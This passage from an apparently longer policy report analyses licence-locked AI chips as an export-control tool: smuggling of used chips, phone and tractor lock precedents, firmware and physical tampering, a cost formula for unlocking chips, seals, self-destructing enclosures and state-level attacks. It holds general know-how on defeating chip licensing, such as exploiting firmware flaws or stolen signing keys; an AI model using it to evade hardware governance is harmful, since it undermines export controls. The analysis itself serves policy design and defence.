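The scheme would also miss chips whose current owners refuse the new firmware. Most of these owners would not be smugglers. Some would worry about outages, and a government or a bank might object to needing American permission. But any chips they later sold second-hand could end up in China and run there without licences. If licensing worked on new chips, smugglers would probably turn to used ones, and a five-year-old H100 that needed no licence might sell for more than its speed alone would justify.

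Old and new chips can also work together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers are getting better at combining different types of hardware in one training run. A developer could use licensed chips openly and add older, unregistered ones to push the run above a limit without the regulator knowing. An existing stock of smuggled Hopper chips would therefore remain useful even to a company that could get only a few new chips.

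*The Closing Window* therefore recommends that governments find existing stockpiles of AI chips, at home and abroad, as well as changing new chips. It also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead, so that chips stay in a few large data centres that are easier to monitor. Neither measure would recover the chips already in China, but the second would leave fewer unlicensed chips spread among many owners.

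### Whether locks deter thieves

Supporters of licensing also expect it to deter diversion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that if chips needed continuing approval, officials could switch off a diverted batch, "discouraging diversion". It gives no evidence for this deterrent effect. The nearest evidence comes from other goods that makers or sellers can lock after a theft.

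Smartphones are the precedent with the most data. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops anyone from setting up a wiped iPhone without the owner's password. The phone needs approval from Apple's servers before it will work again, so the lock is closer to withholding a licence renewal than to a remote off switch. Reuters reported in February 2015 that in the 12 months after the lock was introduced, iPhone thefts fell by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York, while thefts of all smartphones in London halved.

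The figures came from officials who had campaigned for such locks. Because the figures compare one year with the next, policing or a general fall in street crime could also explain part of the drop. A 2014 report by New York's attorney general provides a rough control group in Samsung phones, which mostly had no such lock yet. In the first five months of that year, robberies of Apple products in the city fell by 19 per cent compared with a year earlier, while thefts of Samsung phones rose by more than 40 per cent. The lock therefore probably had an effect, but the contrast also suggests that some thieves switched to phones without one, as smugglers might switch to older chips.

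Locks did not end phone theft. By 2024, when nearly all new smartphones had them, London's police were still recording tens of thousands of thefts a year. In October 2025 they said they had broken up a network suspected of sending as many as 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. Some thieves trick owners into giving up their passwords, and some want to get into the banking apps on a phone that is still unlocked. Thieves can also sell the screen, camera and battery from a phone that stays locked.

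In the best-known case involving farm machinery, Russian troops took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, CNN reported in May 2022. Some were taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the people holding them found that they had been locked remotely. CNN's source, a Ukrainian businessman, said the holders were looking for a way round the lock and could at least sell the machines for parts. The lock kept them from using the machines, at least for a time, but it did not deter the theft, and this single case doesn't show whether it deterred later thieves. The lock also relied on a remote signal, which shielding could stop from reaching a chip.

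AI servers have valuable parts too. A licence that stops the accelerators need not affect the ordinary processors, memory modules, storage drives, network cards and power supplies. Suppose a server costs $400,000 and these parts would resell for a tenth of that. A thief who took 50 servers would still make $2 million, but a front company that had bought them for $20 million would lose $18 million. The lasting market for phone parts is therefore a poor guide to smuggling, in which somebody normally pays the full price at the start.

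The more serious doubt about smuggling is whether the authority would catch it at all. According to Epoch AI, smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At twice the manufacturer's price, a Chinese buyer would pay $800,000 for a $400,000 server that worked for four years. If licences lasted 90 days and every front company were exposed after 180 days, the buyer would expect 225 days of use, or about 15 per cent of the four years. He should then offer about $123,000, which is too little for anyone to profit by smuggling the server to him.

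But Epoch AI's median assumption is that only a quarter of smuggling is detected. If three in four smuggled servers kept their licences, the average buyer could expect 79 per cent of the full value and might pay about $630,000. The smuggler would make less than before but still have $230,000 to cover his costs and the risk of prison. To remove the profit, the authority would have to catch about 59 per cent of diverted servers within 180 days. If buyers paid only one and a half times the original price, 39 per cent would be enough.

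This calculation spreads a server's value evenly over four years, which probably makes licensing look more effective than it would be. A developer that wants the chips for one three-month training run gets much of what it needs from a server that works for only 225 days, and might pay far more than 15 per cent of the normal price for it.

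## Whether tampering can bring diverted chips back into use

A chip is undamaged when its licence expires, so a smuggler's customer could keep training models on it if he could remove the licence check. He can work on that for years in a building that no American inspector will visit. A front company that gets renewals by lying doesn't need to tamper with its chips. But once the authority stops renewing a licence, tampering is the owner's main way to get the chip working again.

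### What has to hold

A chip licence restricts the owner only if several conditions hold at once. Petrie examines how his 2024 firmware design could fail, and most of his defences are standard security features.

| Condition | What its failure would mean | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| The chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed | The owner could install firmware with no licence check | Secure boot |
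| The chip rejects old firmware | He could go back to a version from before licensing | Rollback protection |
| Nobody can change the chip's identity | One licence could serve thousands of chips | A unique identity in protected memory |
| Nobody can rewrite the record of used licences | One licence could last for ever | A one-way counter, or a fresh request at every start |
| The meter counts all the work | A licence would last longer than it should | Several meters that check one another |
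| The chip halts when its allowance runs out | The meter would have no effect | Frequent checks, tied to operations the chip cannot do without |
| The signing keys stay secret | Outsiders could produce valid licences or firmware | Several signers for licences, and close protection of the manufacturer's key |

Some of these defences need an extra step to work. Rollback protection takes effect only after the counter has advanced, so Petrie wants manufacturers to advance it in the factory. Owners of older chips would advance it themselves and prove they had done so with an attestation. If two meters disagree, the chip has to impose a penalty, such as cancelling the rest of the licence. Otherwise the owner could keep trying. Petrie has no general defence for the halt itself, because protecting it depends on how the manufacturer builds it.

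Petrie rates secure boot, rollback protection and protected memory as highly important, but protection against physical tampering as of only medium importance. That ranking makes sense for a first version that has to be ready within a year, but less so for chips already in China, where the owner can take a server apart without anyone noticing.

### One chip or every chip

Some kinds of tampering affect only one chip. An owner who physically alters a chip so that it ignores its meter must repeat the work on each additional chip he wants to unlock. Extracting a chip's secret key likewise lets him impersonate only that chip, because no other chip shares the key.

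Other failures are fleet-wide, meaning that one breach unlocks every chip of the same type. A flaw in the firmware or a stolen signing key could do this. An employee of the chipmaker could also plant a back door or sign firmware that lacks the licence check. After any of these, unlocking another chip might only require copying a file.

Manufacturers routinely fix firmware flaws, but a fix would reach a diverted chip only if its owner installed it. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a flawed release indefinitely on any chip that still accepts it. CNAS points out that licensing can force owners to update, but this works only if the update arrives before the owner learns how to use the flaw, because after that he no longer needs renewals.

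A halted chip could also come back into use years later. Its owner could store it cheaply until somebody found a flaw in the firmware it last ran. By then it would be slower than new chips, but a few thousand chips like it could still train a model.

Nvidia has had a fleet-wide failure of this kind. In February 2021 it released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limit on how fast it could mine cryptocurrency, and said that a secure exchange between the software, the chip and its firmware protected the limit. A few weeks later the company admitted that it had mistakenly released a developer version of its software that removed the limit in some configurations, without anyone having to tamper with the card itself. Nvidia withdrew the software, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Nvidia would presumably take more care with licensing, because much more is at stake in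 export controls than in a commercial limit on mining.

A stolen key would be as damaging as a flaw. A smuggler with the licensing authority's key could issue his own licences, and with the manufacturer's key he could sign firmware that doesn't require one. Nvidia's H100 product brief lists "key revocation", so the company can presumably make chips reject a stolen key. But a diverted chip would continue to accept the key until its owner installed the revocation.

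The best protection against fleet-wide failures is to find flaws before the chips ship. Petrie recommends thorough tests of every firmware release, reviews by outsiders with no ties to the chipmaker, and rewards for researchers who report flaws privately. O'Gara and colleagues suggest formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified. They think verifying every component is unfeasible, but that it may be worthwhile for the most critical ones. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that the security code on some of the small control processors inside Nvidia's chips already appears to have been formally verified. A proof covers only the specified behaviour, and it doesn't prevent a secret key from leaking.

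### The price of a freed chip

Petrie concedes that firmware licensing is open to physical attack unless the hardware changes too. He argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be difficult to apply reliably to the thousands of chips that a training run needs. The argument is plausible, but he gives no figure for the cost or the success rate.

Petrie and Aarne list what determines whether an attack on hardware can scale: how often it succeeds, whether the equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. Most of this fits into a simple formula:

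cost of a working chip = (price + work per chip + fixed cost ÷ number of chips) ÷ success rate

The attacker pays the fixed cost once, for a laboratory, specialists and ruined samples. Dividing by the success rate spreads the cost of the chips he ruins over the ones that survive.

No real figures are public, so these inputs are invented. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, the work on each one costs $5,000, the fixed cost is $100 million, and 80 per cent of attempts succeed. The table compares this case with one where only 40 per cent succeed, and with a firmware flaw that also costs $100 million to find but then costs $100 a chip to exploit and never fails.

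| Chips attempted | Physical tampering, 80% succeed | Physical tampering, 40% succeed | Firmware flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $294,000 | $588,000 | $230,000 |
| 10,000 | $56,000 | $113,000 | $40,000 |
| 100,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 | $31,000 |

A $30,000 chip could sell for $45,000 to $60,000 in China at the mark-ups that Epoch AI gives for smuggled hardware. At an 80 per cent success rate, the cost per freed chip is within that range when tampering with 10,000 chips, and at the bottom of it when tampering with 100,000. Physical attacks can therefore be worthwhile even if they are slow, expensive and wasteful. They become uneconomic below about 7,700 chips, because each freed chip then costs more than $60,000.

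The formula leaves out the cost of smuggling. If a locked chip cost $40,000 by the time it reached the workshop, the price of a working chip in a batch of 10,000 would rise from $56,000 to $69,000, and the business would lose money. The formula also leaves out time. If each chip occupied a specialised machine for a day, ten machines would need almost three years to process 10,000 chips.

Designers can do most by lowering the success rate of tampering. If it fell below about 58 per cent, each working chip would cost more than $60,000 however many chips were tampered with, because the chip and the work on it already cost $35,000 before counting failures. But a lower success rate would not help against a firmware flaw, because exploiting one ruins no chips. Whoever finds such a flaw can also sell it. A buyer who paid $1 million for it could free 500 chips at about $32,000 each.

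### Thieves, resellers and companies

A thief who steals 50 servers gets 400 chips for free. Developing the unlocking method himself would cost him $319,000 per working chip, so he would do better to sell the servers for parts. But if a workshop had already developed the method and charged him only for labour, he would pay $6,250 per working chip. Licensing would therefore work well against thieves until somebody began to sell unlocking as a service.

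Resellers are in a similar position unless they are very large. For the appliance maker's order of 2,400 H100s, the cost would be about $96,000 a chip. A reseller that handled 10,000 chips, roughly what Gate of the Era is thought to have sold in a few months of 2025, could get them working again for $56,000 each. At the top of the price range, that leaves less than $4,000 a chip to cover smuggling and profit.

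The skilled labour may be easier to find than Petrie's argument implies. A Shenzhen company said it repaired up to 500 Nvidia chips a month. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take it 20 months. O'Gara and colleagues also mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted gaming cards for use in data centres. Defeating a security feature is a different and probably harder job, but these businesses show that people can alter and repair graphics hardware in bulk once they know what to do.

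A company's willingness to tamper with its chips depends largely on whether anyone can inspect it. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by CNAS (2024), distinguishes three settings: "minimally adversarial", where owners spend little on attacks and greatly fear discovery; "covertly adversarial", where they will spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery; and "openly adversarial", where they do not care who finds out. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants more Nvidia chips is in one of the first two settings. A Chinese developer with smuggled servers is usually in the third, at least when it comes to discovery by American officials.

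Petrie and Aarne expect a company that fears discovery to trust only a few employees with the secret, because any of them might inform on it. If inspectors check chips at random, the company can tamper with only as many as it could plausibly report lost. They compare such tampering with the fraud at Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in technical changes that let cars cheat emissions tests. The Volkswagen case shows that a large company can organise such a fraud, and that the fraud may be discovered.

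A Chinese developer would not have to hide the work from American inspectors. It would have to tamper with 3,750 chips to get 3,000 working ones, which would cost $231 million, or $77,000 per working chip. Buying 3,000 chips that never needed a licence would cost $90 million to $180 million, depending on whether it paid the manufacturer's price or a smuggler's. It would probably buy those chips for as long as it could find them. Tampering would become more attractive if they grew scarce, or if several developers shared the method. Four developers of this size could split the fixed cost and get their chips for $52,000 each.

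### Seals and self-destruction

A tamper-evident design lets an inspector quickly see that an attack has happened, though it does not prevent one. The simplest version is a seal that nobody can open and close again without leaving a mark. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear materials. They acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

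Seals are useful while inspectors can still reach a chip. If renewal depended on passing an inspection, an owner in Malaysia could lose his licences over a broken seal before the chip left the country. Once the chip is in Shenzhen, no inspector will check the seal. CNAS therefore proposes starting with tamper evidence and inspections, and adding stronger protection in later generations of chips.

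A tamper-responsive design responds to tampering without an inspector. It surrounds the chip with sensors, such as a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if somebody breaks through it. A battery keeps the sensors working while the chip is unplugged or in transit. Petrie and colleagues propose a flexHEG enclosure of this kind.

A tamper response that only erased the chip's secret keys might not be enough against smuggling. The chip could no longer sign attestations, but an owner who has removed the licence check does not need them. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a mechanism meant to control future use has to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can bypass the mechanism. They suggest capacitors that send a destructive surge through critical parts, or microscopic one-way switches throughout the chip that stop it from working once set. They also mention a thin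 layer of reactive material that would burn the circuits, though an earlier report on the project warned that this would cause safety problems and complicate manufacturing.

Self-destruction lowers the success rate in the cost formula, because each failed attempt destroys a whole chip. False alarms could also destroy honest owners' chips. If each chip had a false alarm on average once in a hundred years, a data centre with 30,000 chips would lose 300 a year, or nearly one a day, worth $9 million a year at the assumed price. Anyone who learned to trigger the response on purpose could destroy a lawful data centre. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues makes resistance to such sabotage a requirement, but the danger is similar to the one that Nvidia's Reber described, although a stopped licence, unlike a destroyed chip, can be restored.

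Similar enclosures have protected small security processors, such as those that hold banks' cryptographic keys, for more than 20 years. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American government standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders cannot easily judge their strength.

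AI chips are much harder to enclose because they get so hot. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and its enclosure has to release this heat and still keep tools out. According to a calculation in the interim report, a copper wall two centimetres thick could carry 700 watts away from a chip, but the chip would be 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall. Other ideas include a sealed liquid-cooling loop and a metal foam that lets air through but gives no straight path inside.

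Repairs are another difficulty, because technicians must not open the enclosure. Putting a whole server or rack in one enclosure would make the enclosure easier to design and could leave room for spare chips. It would also help an attacker, who could get at all the chips inside by defeating one enclosure. If an enclosure takes $40,000 of work to defeat and holds eight chips, the work comes to $5,000 a chip, as assumed earlier. If each chip had its own enclosure that took the same work to defeat, a working chip in a batch of 10,000 would cost $100,000 instead of $56,000.

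Some designs need no battery. They derive a secret key from tiny physical variations in the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure also destroys the key. The key would then unlock something the chip needs to run, perhaps its firmware. But Petrie and Aarne point out that if all the chips use the same firmware, an attacker needs to obtain only one unlocked copy, possibly from a single disloyal employee. That copy would weaken the protection of every chip in the fleet.

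### Licensing built into the circuits

A sealed box protects a licence check that sits in one place, whereas Petrie's 2025 design uses security blocks to spread the check across the chip.

Using many blocks helps because small chances of failure add up. Suppose an attacker had to alter 5,000 blocks and succeeded with each one 99.9 per cent of the time. If the failures were independent, he would have less than a 1 per cent chance of altering them all. Having many blocks would help much less against a flaw in their shared design, because an attack that worked on one block without physical changes might work on all of them. A stolen signing key would also unlock every block that relied on it.

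Petrie and Aarne think that building the licensing processor into the main chip also makes it harder to divert chips from the supply chain. If the processor were a separate part, a thief could divert the chips before anyone attached it. The interim report describes an alternative, which is to pair the two parts cryptographically so that the AI chip will not run without its own licensing processor.

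O'Gara and colleagues also propose making chips less alike, for instance by putting key parts in circuits that the manufacturer can configure differently. An attacker who defeated one version would then unlock only a fraction of the chips. Under the cost formula, if 10,000 chips were split evenly among five versions that each cost $100 million to defeat, the price of a working chip would rise from $56,000 to $106,000. But the chipmaker would have to design, test and update all five versions, and each might have its own flaws.

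These designs would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such hardware to the leading chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier training. If a chipmaker began in December 2026, both steps would be complete between about mid-2030 and late 2034.

### What outsiders have tested

Independent researchers could test only the parts, because there was no finished product to attack. O'Gara and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had yet tested existing anti-tamper techniques extensively on the high-performance chips used for AI training. Much of the earlier research was on smart cards and small controllers, which use far less power and run much more slowly. O'Gara's team suggests testing some methods on reconfigurable chips if AI chipmakers will not cooperate.

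A security feature's good record in ordinary use is weak evidence that it would withstand tampering by whoever holds the chip, since commercial security features seldom have to resist the device's owner. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its system for protecting customers' data on its chips could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

The flexHEG researchers were building a demonstration model from ordinary components for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. It could help show that the parts work together, but not how much a determined attacker would have to spend.

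O'Gara and colleagues also find that some hardware attacks are getting easier as laboratory equipment becomes cheaper and more capable, but that security features are getting harder to find as chips become denser and more complex. Nobody has shown which trend matters more for AI chips. The $5,000 and the 80 per cent in the cost formula could therefore be much too high or much too low, and any claim that tampering scales badly could also be wrong.

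### A state with its own laboratories

The 2024 interim report said it was unclear whether states could get into the best secure enclosures. The following year, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, but that the cost per device was hard to estimate. For smuggling, that cost matters most, because a laboratory that spends six months opening one enclosure can steal the secrets inside but gains only one chip.

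A government that had openly decided to break the restriction could, in their view, assign thousands of specialists to look for flaws. It could use a flaw in the firmware or licensing logic on every chip of that type in the country, and could set up a production line to exploit a physical weakness. At the invented prices, buying and tampering with 100,000 chips would cost $3.6 billion, a little over a fifth of what Chinese buyers spent on H20s, and would yield 80,000 working chips.

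States can also target the people and factories behind the chip. An intelligence service might recruit somebody with access to a signing key, or have a subtle weakness added to the design. Requiring several signers and careful audits makes this harder, but many people handle a modern chip before it is first switched on. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey the dangers from design to production. They find that no single countermeasure gives enough protection and recommend several layers of defence.

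Even a state that could defeat a new design might need a long time to do it. Suppose it took two years, and the total computing power of Nvidia's chips kept doubling every ten months, the rate Petrie cites. Chips that had stopped at the start would then return with their share of that total down by about four-fifths. The state could use chips of the same design that arrived later without this delay. O'Gara and colleagues therefore put some hope in the industry's practice of replacing its chips every two or three years, since a new generation can fix the weaknesses of the last and make attackers start again.
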